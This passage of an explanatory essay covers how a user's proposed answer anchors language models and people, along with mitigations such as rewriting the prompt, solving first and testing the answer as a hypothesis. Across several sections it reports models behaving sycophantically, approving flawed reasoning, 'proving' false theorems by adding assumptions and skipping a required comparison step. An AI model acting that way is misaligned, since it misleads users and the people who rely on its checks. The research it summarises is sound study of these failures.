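The 3 percent works as a control. For the AI-first encounters, Everett and colleagues compared the AI's list with diagnoses from clinicians in the other group, which the AI had never seen. Any overlap was a coincidence, as you would expect when two competent parties read the same case. This accounts for about 3 of the 48 points, and seeing the clinician's answers probably accounts for most of the other 45. The difference is based on 14 encounters against 1, and with samples this small, a rough 95 percent interval for it runs from 25 to 64 points.

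But seeing the answers can produce overlap without anchoring. The AI gave five diagnoses and the clinicians gave three, so it could list all of theirs as a courtesy and still put the diagnosis it considered most likely at the top. Some of the clinicians' diagnoses may also have been good ideas that the AI would otherwise have missed. Listing those would break the instruction, but the AI could still be justified in changing its answer. An AI that has just read a clinician's wording will also probably reuse it, which makes a match easier for GPT-4o to spot.

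Counting only complete overlap also makes the change look larger. If the three matches were independent, overlap rates of 3 and 48 percent would mean the chance of matching any single diagnosis was about one-third and four-fifths, respectively. However, six physicians in the clinician-first group didn't always follow the procedure, and some pasted in only the case. Any such encounters in the sample would have lowered the overlap and made the change look smaller.

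Anchoring could therefore explain up to about 45 of the 48 points, but we can't tell from these data how much less it actually explains. The cause may not matter much to the physician. A doctor who finds all three of their diagnoses in a list labeled independent will naturally take this as confirmation, but the match is much weaker evidence than it appears. The trial ran in the winter of 2024–25 with a GPT-4 model that wasn't trained to write a long trace before replying, so a current reasoning model might follow the instruction better.

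### Rewriting the prompt

Another method is to change what the model reads. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, had a model rewrite the prompt before answering it. If $x$ is the original prompt and $P(x)$ is a request to rewrite it, the two steps are

$$x' \sim \mathrm{LLM}(P(x)), \qquad y \sim \mathrm{LLM}(x').$$

The model first writes a cleaned-up prompt $x'$, then writes its answer $y$ from $x'$ alone. One version of the instruction was to extract the part of the user's text that was "unbiased and not their opinion". For the physics student, $x'$ would be the question and its four options, without "I think it's B."

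According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), rewriting the question without the user's answer before solving it beat ordinary prompting on three kinds of task that contained opinions or irrelevant information: factual questions, math word problems and longer pieces of writing. The model still sees the user's answer during the rewriting step, but it only has to copy out a question at that point, so the answer has fewer chances to cause errors than it would over a long solution.

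Deleting the assumption doesn't work for "Why is the acceleration zero at the top?", because it is part of the question, so somebody has to reword the question. Dubois and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested having a model reword the user's statement as a question. They also compared questions with statements about hobbies, social relationships, mental health and medicine, using GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each question had ten corresponding statements, which varied in how certain the speaker sounded, whether the view belonged to "I" or "the user", and whether it was for or against. Graders scored sycophancy 24 percentage points higher for the statements than for the questions, and higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes".

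The researchers then tried two ways of turning statements back into questions. In the one-step version, they told the answering model to rephrase the user's message as a question before responding. In the two-step version, a separate model rephrased the message and passed on the question. Both reduced sycophancy substantially more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and the two-step version worked best. This is consistent with the original statement doing some harm when it is left in view, although the two versions also differ in other ways.

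The questions were debatable, so the results don't show that rephrasing makes models more accurate. Rephrasing also leaves the proposed answer in the prompt. The rephrased question "Is the acceleration zero at the top?" no longer reveals that the student thinks it is, but a model could still anchor on zero.

### Running the question separately

System 2 Attention has a drawback from the point of view of anyone who thinks the user's answer is evidence, which is that the model never gets it back. A separate run followed by a comparison fixes this. It goes roughly as follows:

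1. Software splits the user's message into the question, with any facts needed to answer it, and the proposed answer, with any reasons for it.
2. The model solves the question in a fresh conversation that doesn't contain the proposed answer.
3. The software saves the model's answer and its working.
4. In a further call, the model reads both answers and the reasons for each, and decides what to tell the user.

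In *Diagnostic Teammate*, a web tool modeled on the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI and the clinician each form their diagnoses before seeing the other's. The tool then combines the diagnoses and marks who suggested each one. The case description has a separate box, so nobody has to separate the clinician's opinion from it. The tool illustrates this design but isn't evidence that the design improves diagnoses.

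Dror recommends a similar division of labor in court, in which one judge rules on whether evidence is admissible and another, who never sees the excluded evidence, hears the case. A judge has to look at evidence before excluding it, and Dror expects it to affect that judge's later decisions.

Solving the problem first gives the model an independent answer, which the calculations for combining two opinions need. If the model and the user disagree, the model can look for the step where their reasoning differs. The student with the ball would get C and an explanation of why zero velocity doesn't mean zero acceleration, and would know that the model reached C independently.

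### What solving first costs

The extra computation is often modest, because the separate run replaces reasoning the model would have written anyway. If solving the problem takes 4,000 tokens, splitting the message takes 200 and comparing the answers takes 1,000, the total is 30 percent higher than for solving alone. The comparison takes more tokens when the user has submitted a long solution, since checking it line by line can take as much work as solving the problem.

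Measuring the model's confidence takes more computation than getting an answer, which needs only one run, and the calculations require both. One could run the question ten times and count how often each answer comes up. But if the true rate for an answer is 60 percent, ten runs will estimate it with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes nearly 100 runs, which few questions justify. Even with 100 runs, how often the model gives an answer is not the same as how likely that answer is to be right.

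Removing the proposed answer can also remove information that the model needs to understand the question. Suppose someone asks, "What's the capital of Georgia? I think it's Atlanta." The second sentence makes it clear that they mean the American state. Without it, the model might reasonably say Tbilisi, and the comparison step would then find a disagreement where there isn't one. Similarly, when a patient writes, "I think it's the same infection I had last year," the sentence contains medical history as well as a proposed diagnosis, and removing it changes the case the model has to solve. A careful split would keep "I had an infection last year" and hold back the guess. But the two aren't always this easy to separate, and even here the model could fairly easily infer the guess from what remains.

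Finally, the model can still give in to the user when it compares the two answers, even if its own unaided answer was good. Models also sometimes skip the comparison. In 10 percent of the clinician-first cases, Everett and colleagues' assistant did not display the joint analysis it was supposed to produce.

Showing the model both solutions without saying whose is whose may help. Kim and Khashabi found that models endorse a rival argument less often when they judge it side by side with their own than when a user raises it as a follow-up. But removing the labels also hides whether the user is a first-year student or a professor of physics, which affects how much weight a bare assertion deserves. A developer could have the model judge the unlabeled arguments first and learn who wrote them afterwards. If the model then switches from its own answer to the user's, the saved run makes the change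 visible, and someone can check whether anything the user supplied justified it.

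## The case for treating the user's answer as a hypothesis to test

A model can treat the user's answer as a hypothesis and look for a test that the answer would probably fail if it were wrong. This is an alternative to both counting the answer as evidence at once and keeping it out of sight until the work is done. On this view, a student's choice of B doesn't make B more likely. It tells the model which option to test, and the test supplies the evidence. The choice can also help the model work out what the student is asking.

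### When checking is cheaper than solving

Suppose a user asks for the largest solution of $x^3 - 4x^2 - 7x + 10 = 0$ and adds, "I think it's 5." Solving a cubic from scratch means hunting for a factor or working through a long formula. Checking takes one line:

$$5^3 - 4(5^2) - 7(5) + 10 = 125 - 100 - 35 + 10 = 0.$$

If the user had said 4, the same line would have come to −18, and the model could have dropped 4 at once.

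The check shows that 5 is a solution, but the user asked for the largest one, and 1 and −2 would have passed the same check. The model still has to find the other two solutions and confirm that they are smaller. The user's answer makes this easier, because dividing the cubic by $x - 5$ leaves a quadratic, $x^2 + x - 2 = 0$.

Many problems have answers that are easier to check than to find. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, and it is still open according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes an extreme case from number theory in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案* (2026). Mathematicians had tried for decades to prove that objects called Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. An OpenAI model found a proof, which mathematicians cut to five pages that an expert can check in a few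 hours.

For other questions, testing the user's answer takes as much work as finding the answer from scratch. If a user asks which of four treaties came first and suggests B, the model has to compare all four dates to confirm it.

If the user's answer is wrong, the model still has to solve the problem after checking it. Suppose a decisive check takes $c$ tokens, solving takes $s$, and the user is right with probability $r$. Checking first takes $c + (1-r)s$ tokens on average, which is less than $s$ only if $c < rs$. With a check of 300 tokens, a solution of 4,000 and a user who is right half the time, the average is 2,300 tokens. If the check takes 3,000 tokens, the average is 5,000, and the model would use fewer tokens by ignoring the suggestion and solving the problem directly.

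### What a passed check is worth

Suppose a user with a fever, a cough and aching muscles asks, "Is it flu?" The symptoms fit flu, but they also fit COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus. If the three were equally likely beforehand and each causes these symptoms equally often, the probability of flu is still one in three. Checking that the symptoms fit the user's answer therefore doesn't help identify which of the three it is.

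The patient's question differs from the cubic in its likelihood ratio. Here $s$ now stands for the chance that a right answer passes the check, and $f$ for the chance that a wrong one does. A pass multiplies the odds that the answer is right by $s/f$. If right answers always pass, an answer that started at even odds ends with probability $1/(1+f)$ of being right. That is 99 percent if 1 in 100 wrong answers would pass, 67 percent if half would, and 53 percent if 9 in 10 would. A pass is therefore stronger evidence when a wrong answer would be more likely to fail. For the patient's question, $f$ equals $s$, so a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

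The value of $f$ must be estimated from the wrong answers people actually give. Checking the units of a physics answer would catch most random formulas, but it would miss one of the most likely mistakes, forgetting the one-half in $\tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, because the result is still a distance in meters. A second check helps only if it catches wrong answers that passed the first, so rereading the same derivation may add very little.

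A model that always finds fault is no better than one that always approves, because it rejects right answers about as often as wrong ones. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that the same ordinary models missed flawed statements in research proofs and rejected sound proofs over gaps that weren't there or conventions that the writers hadn't spelled out.

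*Theorist Toolbox*, a 2026 guide to using AI in economic theory, offers a good principle for choosing checks: "verification must come from a source the prover cannot satisfy by agreement". Arithmetic, running the code and using a proof checker all qualify. For the patient, a swab test would do. If the swab is positive in 70 percent of flu cases and 2 percent of other cases, a positive result multiplies the odds by 35 and raises the probability of flu from one in three to about 95 percent. The model can't take the swab, but it can tell the patient that the symptoms don't settle the question and that a swab probably would.

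### What the answer reveals about the question

A guess can clarify what the user is asking, as "Atlanta" did for the capital of Georgia. Someone who asks, "How many people live in Paris? I think it's about 11 million," probably means the whole urban area, which has about that many people, rather than the city itself, which has roughly 2 million. The guess can also show which units the user wants. "How long does sunlight take to reach us? I think it's about 500" is right in seconds, so it would be a mistake to reply "No, it's about 8.3", which is the same time in minutes. A user who guesses 499.0 seconds probably wants more precision than one who guesses "a few minutes".

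A wrong answer helps a tutor mainly by suggesting what the student has misunderstood. A student who picks B for the ball has probably confused zero velocity with zero acceleration, while one who picks D, "downward but smaller than before", may think gravity weakens as the ball slows. Both need to hear that the answer is C, but they need different explanations. In *Position*, a paper on AI tutors, Kasneci and Kasneci argue that good teaching has to bring the misconception into the open and challenge it supportively. The paper introduces EduFrameTrap, a benchmark with 360 families of misconceptions and 3,240 test items, according to *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026). Kasneci and Kasneci found that models that resist a misleading change of context can still give in when a student writes "my notes say I'm right" or asks not to be told they are wrong.

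Using the answer to interpret the question is also risky, because almost any answer is right for some question. The Paris user may believe that 11 million people live within the city limits. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in mathematics in *Beyond Benchmarks*. On their BrokenArXiv test, which gives models false claims to prove, some models add an assumption, call it "standard", and prove a different statement. If a model can adjust the question until the answer fits, the check can't fail, so passing it is no evidence that the answer is right. The model can avoid most of this by stating its interpretation, as in "About 11 million in the urban area, but only 2 million in the city itself."

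### How a user's framing narrows the alternatives

If a patient asks "Is it flu?", a model that tests only that possibility can assess it fairly and still fail to consider COVID-19 or RSV.

Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, tested this sort of framing on five older OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. Each model answered five versions of 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, which covers 57 subjects. One version had no suggestion. In two, a simulated student asked "Is it...?" about a single option, the right one in one version and a wrong one in the other. In the last two, the student wrote "I'm thinking it's either..." and named two options, either both wrong or one right and one wrong.

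Mentioning the right answer raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and mentioning only wrong ones lowered it by up to 15, with both extremes coming from GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model. The gap between the most harmful and most helpful wording was about 30 points for that model and 8 for GPT-4o. The newer GPT-4.1 moved more than GPT-4o did, so the effect didn't simply shrink with each release. When students are right half the time, equal gains and losses cancel out and average accuracy doesn't change, but the students who were wrong get worse help than if they hadn't suggested an answer.

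One question shows the narrowing. With no suggestion from the student, GPT-4.1-nano gave the right option, B, a probability of 63.7 percent. When the student was torn between A and D, B's probability fell to zero and D's rose from 14.2 to 99.9 percent, even though the student had never said that B was wrong. *Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (2025) reports a related effect, in which leaving a correct option out of a prompt biases models toward the options that remain.

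Arvin attributes the shifts to sycophancy, but a model may favor an answer simply because the prompt repeats it, as the LessWrong post *towards a science of evals for sycophancy* points out. Arvin's models also had to reply with a single letter, so they could not check the suggested answer first. The result therefore shows how strongly mentioning an answer can sway a model that responds immediately, but not whether it would sway a reasoning model that tests the suggestion.

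To reduce bias, the model could list other possible answers before testing the user's, much like the "consider the opposite" technique that psychologists use. It would then look for a check whose result depends on which answer is correct.

### How well models check users' work

The argument for testing the user's answer as a hypothesis assumes that models are good at testing. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, gave nine reasoning models math solutions to grade. Every model marked solutions as flawed at least 97 percent of the time when both the reasoning and the final answer were wrong. The models did worse on solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning, such as steps in scrambled order or an argument that assumed its own conclusion. GPT-5 caught 51.6 percent of these, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, caught 83.4 percent. People caught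 74.5 percent, but on an easier set of problems.

The models often solved the problem themselves, found that the answers matched, and then overlooked or excused the faulty steps. One solution used a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to conclude that a collection had 20 toy trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited it with an equation it didn't contain. For each of four open models, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that the model had accepted and added 1 to the final answer. The models then rejected 50 to 87 percent of these solutions, even though the reasoning in them was unchanged.

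So a model that solves the problem first will usually catch a wrong answer, but it can easily miss bad reasoning behind a right one. If the physics student had written, "C, because gravity is strongest at the top," a model that compared only letters would have approved it. The models also used more tokens to grade solutions with right answers but bad reasoning than to solve the problems, whereas people spent less time grading than solving.

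Proofs are harder to check, since there is often no final answer to compare. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had models judge 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Dividing their acceptance and rejection rates gives the worth of each verdict:

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Acceptance multiplies the odds by | Rejection divides the odds by |
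|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 1.6 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 3.0 | 3.5 |

If a proof has a 50 percent chance of being valid, acceptance by Opus 4.8 raises that chance only to 61 percent, and acceptance by GPT-5.5 raises it to 75 percent. Opus 4.8's rejections are much stronger evidence than its approvals. These models are no longer the newest, and Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs that looked plausible and were hard to judge, so models should do better on ordinary homework. GPT-5.5 rejected 73 percent of the invalid proofs but adequately explained the fault in only 55 percent.

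Repeating the check can help. Kong and colleagues trained a separate checker that accepts a proof only if eight independent passes all accept it, and the checker beat GPT-5.5 on proofs it hadn't seen. If Opus 4.8's errors were independent from one pass to the next, the same rule would cut its acceptance of bad proofs from 62 percent to about 2 percent, but it would also reject a quarter of the good ones. A model tends to miss the same flaw each time, so the real gain would be smaller.

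Having a correct solution also helps a model check an answer, which is a reason to solve the problem first. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to US olympiad problems and measured how well models' grades agreed with experts', where 1 is perfect agreement. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, the best model reached 0.53. With both, the models generally did better but stayed below 0.70, while two experts agreed with each other at 0.76.

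Sometimes the model needs to test an assumption in the question itself. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 workshop paper, introduces two tests. One has models grade solutions that include images, and the other gives them synthetic math problems with contradictory conditions. On the contradictory problems, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting behaved sycophantically 36 percent of the time. The rate was 70 percent after the researchers excluded problems beyond the model's competence, which suggests that lack of ability doesn't explain the failures. Further training on preferences made the sycophancy worse, but adjusting the model's internal activations reduced it.

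*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly toward yes and others toward no, so the name "yes-bias" doesn't fit every model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested ten frontier models on moral questions and traced the largest apparent biases almost entirely to surface features of the answer format. A model that leans toward no would look independent on a test with only wrong suggestions, so a fair test needs right ones as well.

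The best models have become much better at rejecting false claims. INSAIT's *BrokenMath*, a 2025 benchmark, contains 504 false theorems adapted from competition problems, and GPT-5 produced "proofs" of 29 percent of them. *Are you the asshole?*, an article about the results, reports that a DeepSeek model did so for 70.2 percent, but for only 36.1 percent when instructed to check each statement before trying to prove it. Dekoninck and colleagues found no false proofs in GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses to the August 2026 edition of BrokenArXiv, which uses claims that recent research papers refuted. The model identified the claim as false in 77 responses and wrote that it couldn't prove it in the other 91.

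Some current models are less careful. Gemini 4 Argon scored between 40 and 54 percent on the three latest editions of BrokenArXiv, below the 66.7 percent a model would get by always answering "I can't prove this." The prompts also ask models only to *try* to prove the claim, which makes it easier to admit failure than when a user writes, "I'm sure this is true, so just give me the proof."

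## Whether people can set aside an answer they have seen

Solving a problem before considering the user's answer only helps if the answer doesn't influence the solving. People who doubt that a model can ignore the answer while solving often cite psychology, where researchers have spent fifty years giving people a number and measuring how far it moves their estimates.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the classic experiment. The researchers spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of each person, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 percent among people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent among those whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't shrink the gap.

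People can also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave other students the same numbers in ascending order. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. The median estimates were 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

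*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten in *Management Science*, pooled 2,601 anchoring effects and found a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person who saw a high anchor would give a higher estimate than about 80 percent of the people who saw a low one. Publication bias was extensive, but the effect stayed large after a correction for it. Results varied enormously between studies, and the effect shrank or vanished when the anchor was a random number, measured something different from the estimate, or was "incidental", meaning people just happened to see it. A comment on the LessWrong post *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* mentions one incidental-number result that disappeared when researchers repeated the study with a much larger sample.

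A user's proposed answer is seldom random or incidental, so the larger effects are the relevant ones. These effects are also the hardest to interpret, because people should give some weight to a number that looks informative.

### Why an anchor pulls

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring by proposing that people start from the anchor and don't move far enough. Someone guessing when George Washington became president might start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and move forward until a year seems late enough. They would then stop at the early end of the range of plausible years.

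If people stop too soon when adjusting their estimates away from a number they have seen, paying them for accuracy should make them adjust further, but for decades it didn't seem to. Many psychologists therefore switched to selective accessibility, a theory Strack and Mussweiler proposed in 1997. On this theory, asking whether the Mississippi is longer than 1,200 miles makes people test whether it might be 1,200 miles long. That brings to mind facts that fit such a length, and people base their estimates on those facts.

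Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, defended the older theory. They imagined someone guessing how many hairs a buffalo has, who starts from 500,000 and moves to 520,000 without really knowing whether the true number is higher or lower. If offered money for accuracy, this person may worry about having gone too far and move back. In their experiments, incentives moved people further from the anchor only when they knew which direction to adjust.

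More recent evidence counts against the simple version of this theory, in which people move steadily away from the anchor. If they did, people who are rushed should end up closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. In one, people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was half or double the true length. Estimates were about 1,570 kilometers longer after high hints than after low ones. A time limit halved the time people typically took, but it didn't significantly strengthen the anchoring. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

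These studies aren't decisive. The hurried group in the river study reported barely more time pressure than the others, and in two of the studies an unusual answer format made the anchoring disappear, so time pressure had little to change. Röseler and colleagues suspect that people move away from the anchor and then partly back. They also regard selective accessibility as falsified, because other researchers failed to replicate some of its main results. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, also found results that fit adjustment theories better than selective accessibility.

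People may also avoid estimates that feel extreme. In *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons had people forecast the total points in basketball games by adjusting an expert's prediction. The last digit of each person's phone number set the largest adjustment they could make. When the limit was 6 points, 44 percent of forecasts were the full 6 points away from the prediction. When it was 15, 57 percent were at least 6 points away. The limit had nothing to do with basketball, so it seems to have mattered because a 6-point change felt extreme when it was the largest one allowed.

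Each explanation would call for a different remedy. Thinking for longer would help someone who stops too soon, but someone who recalls only supporting facts could just collect more of them. Someone who avoids extreme estimates may have reasoned well and then held back from stating the result.

### Guessing a date after seeing someone else's

The experiments closest to the dispute about models are in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis* (Koehler and Beauregard, 2006). They separate sensible use of someone's answer from influence that people don't notice.

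The first experiment involved 120 students at the University of Waterloo and 100 historical events, such as the fall of the Roman Empire and the completion of the Empire State Building. Forty students acted as advisers and guessed the year of each event. Each adviser had two partners, one who guessed the year before seeing the adviser's guess and one who guessed after seeing it. Both partners knew only one thing about the adviser, that he or she was a randomly chosen earlier participant.

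Both partners then judged how likely it was that the true year fell within a range around the adviser's date. The range was wider for older events, so a date of 1920 gave 1910 to 1930, and 1520 gave 1460 to 1580. By this point, both partners had the same information, which was their own knowledge and the adviser's date. If people just combined the two, when they saw the date wouldn't affect their confidence.

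The students who saw the date first typically guessed within 12 years of it, compared with 46 years for those who guessed first. These are averages on a logarithmic scale, which keeps a few huge misses about ancient events from dominating. This gap alone doesn't show bias, since the date was a reasonable hint to use. The confidence ratings are stronger evidence of bias. The date-first students gave the range a 53.1 percent chance of containing the true year, compared with 48.1 percent for the guess-first students. The range actually contained the true year 18.5 percent of the time.

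Koehler and Beauregard call this an illusion of confirmation. Seeing the adviser's date shifts what students think is their own opinion, and they then treat the resulting agreement as support for the adviser. The illusion is small compared with the overconfidence in both groups, which the researchers attribute partly to a response scale that started at 50 percent.

In the second experiment, all 151 students saw dates from one adviser of typical accuracy. Half of the date-first students also rated how much the adviser had influenced each guess. Their most common rating was 10 out of 10, so they knew they were using the date. But rating the influence didn't reduce their extra confidence.

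The third experiment tested directly whether people can set an answer aside. Each of 88 students guessed the date of each event twice, first giving their own guess and then a final one that could take the adviser's date into account. The date-first students saw the adviser's date before either guess and were told to make their first guess what it would have been "had you not seen the guess".

| Experiment and guess | Distance from adviser's date, guessed first | Distance, saw date first | Confidence in adviser's date, guessed first | Confidence, saw date first |
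|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 46 years | 12 years | 48.1% | 53.1% |
| Second | 53 years | 11 years | 50.9% | 54.3% |
| Third, own guess | 57 years | 22 years | | |
| Third, final guess | 22 years | 14 years | 48.8% | 54.4% |

The instruction seems to have removed only about two-fifths of the pull, based on a logarithmic-scale comparison of the second and third experiments, which used the same events and adviser. The date-first students' supposedly independent guesses were still only 22 years from the adviser's date, as close as the other group came when it was free to use the date. The date-first students then counted the adviser's opinion a second time by using the date again in their final guesses, which ended up 14 years away.

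They didn't do this by trusting the adviser more. Both groups gave their own guess similar weight when combining it with the adviser's date (0.68 for the date-first students and 0.62 for the others). Across both groups, students were more confident in the adviser's date when their own guess was closer to it. Adjusting for that distance cut the confidence gap between the groups from 5.5 points to 0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero. The illusion of confirmation would produce this result, although the adjustment can't prove that it was the cause.

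People also have trouble setting aside answers that aren't numbers. Koehler and Beauregard describe a 1993 study in which Kelley and Lindsay showed people a list of plausible answers to general knowledge questions and told them that every answer on it was wrong. The participants still gave those answers more often and more confidently than they would have without seeing the list.

### When people push good advice away

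In some experiments, seeing advice first has made people less likely to follow it. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, ran five studies comparing people who saw advice before forming an opinion with people who formed an opinion first and could revise it after seeing the advice. Those who saw the advice first were less likely to end up close to it, and more likely to find fault with it and look for other clues.

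The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two of the studies, in which people guessed someone's age from a photograph. In one, 605 people could earn a bonus for guessing within three years of the true age. The advice was fairly good because it was the median guess of a separate group. People who saw the advice first trusted it less and tended to guess a little above or below it. Among those who guessed first, people whose guesses were close to the advice became confident and followed it, while people whose guesses were far from it tended to ignore it.

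The other study, with 1,232 people, included bad advice, such as telling someone that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. People who saw the bad advice before guessing shifted their guesses toward it. Guessing first led to more accurate answers overall, because people who did so moved away from good advice less and were less influenced by bad advice. Either order was better than getting no advice.

The quality of the advice probably explains much of the difference from the history experiments. A median guess is close to what many people would say anyway, so people who guess first often match it, which is real confirmation. A single student's date could be far from anyone else's guess, much like the bad advice about ages. The photograph also gave people something to check the advice against, while a student who knew nothing about the Ming dynasty had only the adviser's date.

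People who already have an opinion usually give advice too little weight. The standard measure of this is

$$w = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

Someone who first estimates 150, is advised that the answer is 163 and settles on 155 has given the advice a weight of 5/13, or 0.38. The average weight is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3, according to Himmelstein and Budescu (2022). If the adviser is equally accurate and makes independent errors, the best weight is 0.5, which halves the error variance. A weight of 0.25 reduces the variance by 37.5 percent, which is three-quarters of the maximum reduction.

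In *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) agree that people's estimates would be more accurate if they gave advice more weight. One explanation for why they give it too little is that people know more facts that support their own view than someone else's. Hütter and Ache (2016) build on this explanation in *Seeking advice*.

Koehler and Beauregard point out that seeing an answer can shift your own guess without your noticing, which could offset this habit of underweighting advice. Suppose you would guess 1800 for some event and an equally knowledgeable adviser says 1900. The best combined estimate is 1850, but giving the adviser's answer a weight of 0.25 would put you at 1825. If seeing 1900 first had moved your own guess to 1833, the same weight would take you to 1850. Your estimate would be right on average, but you would trust it too much, because you would think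 that you and the adviser had independently come within 67 years of each other when the real gap was 100.

### The objection that following advice is no bias

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects to calling it a bias when people follow advice they have reason to trust. He criticizes two experiments in which Rastogi and colleagues asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class, with an AI system's predictions to help them. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85 percent accurate and chose practice examples that matched that figure, but they made it only 58 percent accurate in the first experiment's main task. Workers who followed its mistakes were acting reasonably on what they had been told.

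In the second experiment, the methods that led workers to follow fewer wrong predictions also led them to follow fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. Collins thinks people usually have the opposite problem to anchoring when they use statistical predictions, and change forecasts that are better than their own. In data he reanalyzed from another study, people who could change ten of a statistical model's forecasts made them less accurate.

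The objection is right about much of what researchers call anchoring. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, anchors that carried less information about the answer had less effect, as they should.

But the objection doesn't undermine Koehler and Beauregard's third experiment. The adviser's date affected guesses that students were supposed to make without it, which shouldn't have happened however good the date was. Confidence also differed between two groups that saw the same information in a different order. Those results show a bias in how people used the advice, even if using it was sensible.

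### What weakens the pull

Warning people about anchoring seems to do little. Koehler and Beauregard cite a 1996 study by Wilson and colleagues in which neither warnings nor incentives eliminated the effect. Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, argued that both could work on anchors people came up with themselves, such as 1776 when estimating the year Washington was elected president. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, repeated studies of this kind with 657 people and found that warnings made no difference, whether people came up with the anchor themselves or were given it. Warnings may fail because people can't tell how far the anchor has shifted their estimate, and so don't know how much to correct.

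The evidence on incentives is mixed. Schley and Weingarten found smaller anchoring effects in studies that used incentives, while *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that incentives had little or no effect. The second result deserves more weight because the researchers deliberately varied the incentives, whereas the first compares studies that can differ in many other ways.

In both papers, debiasing techniques reduced anchoring. One technique is to consider the opposite, which means looking for reasons the suggested answer might be wrong. Suppose an adviser says the Hudson's Bay Company was founded in 1770. Someone using the technique would ask why that might be too late, and might remember that a Stuart king granted the company's charter, which points to the 1600s. The correct year is 1670. If anchors work by bringing supporting facts to mind, looking for opposing facts should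 partly offset them. The technique should help less if people are just reluctant to give an extreme answer.

Looking for faults can also go too far. Rader and colleagues' advice-first participants did something like this without being asked, and it made them less accurate when the advice was good. A person who considers the opposite still has to judge how strong the objections are, and can't recover the guess they would have made without the advice.

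Guessing first preserves a person's independent guess, and it was also more accurate in the age experiments. But people with a guess of their own tend to give advice too little weight. Guessing first may also lead them to influence the adviser, since Reif and colleagues found that people who have thought harder before asking for advice are more likely to reveal their own conclusion.

### What could carry over to a model

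The illusion of confirmation requires only that an answer influences later work and that whoever does the work can't tell by how much. A model could meet both conditions too, because it conditions every step of its reasoning trace on the user's answer. If it then treats the trace as independent support for that answer, it makes the same mistake as the date-first students. The overlap between clinicians' diagnoses and the AI's "independent" ones in the trial by Everett and colleagues would fit this pattern, though it has other possible causes.

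Selective recall is less certain to carry over to models. Psychologists still disagree about whether it explains anchoring in people, and a model doesn't search its memory the way a person does. But a model that has read "I think it's B" could write an argument for B early in its reasoning, and everything it wrote afterwards would depend partly on that argument. The students who extrapolated from their first few multiplications made a similar error, though no one had suggested an answer to them.

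Explanations based on effort and motives carry over least well from people to models. A person may stop adjusting because thinking is tiring, or avoid an extreme estimate because it feels uncomfortable. A model's training determines how long it reasons and how willing it is to contradict a user, so a payment that fails to change a student's guess is little evidence of what training could do. A developer can also delete the proposed answer and run the question again, which isn't possible with a person who has already seen it.

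People tend to underweight advice, possibly because they know more of the reasons for their own view. If the same is true of models, one that reads the user's answer before working on the problem has no reasons of its own to weigh against it, and may accept a bad answer. A model that solves the problem first has a full trace of reasons for its own answer and perhaps a single line from the user, so it may reject the user's answer even when it is right.

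## What a suggested answer does to a model's reasoning

A reasoning model can write thousands of words before it replies. Researchers have found that models sometimes discover why a user's suggested answer is wrong as they work through the problem, and sometimes use the extra room to build a case for it.

### With and without written reasoning

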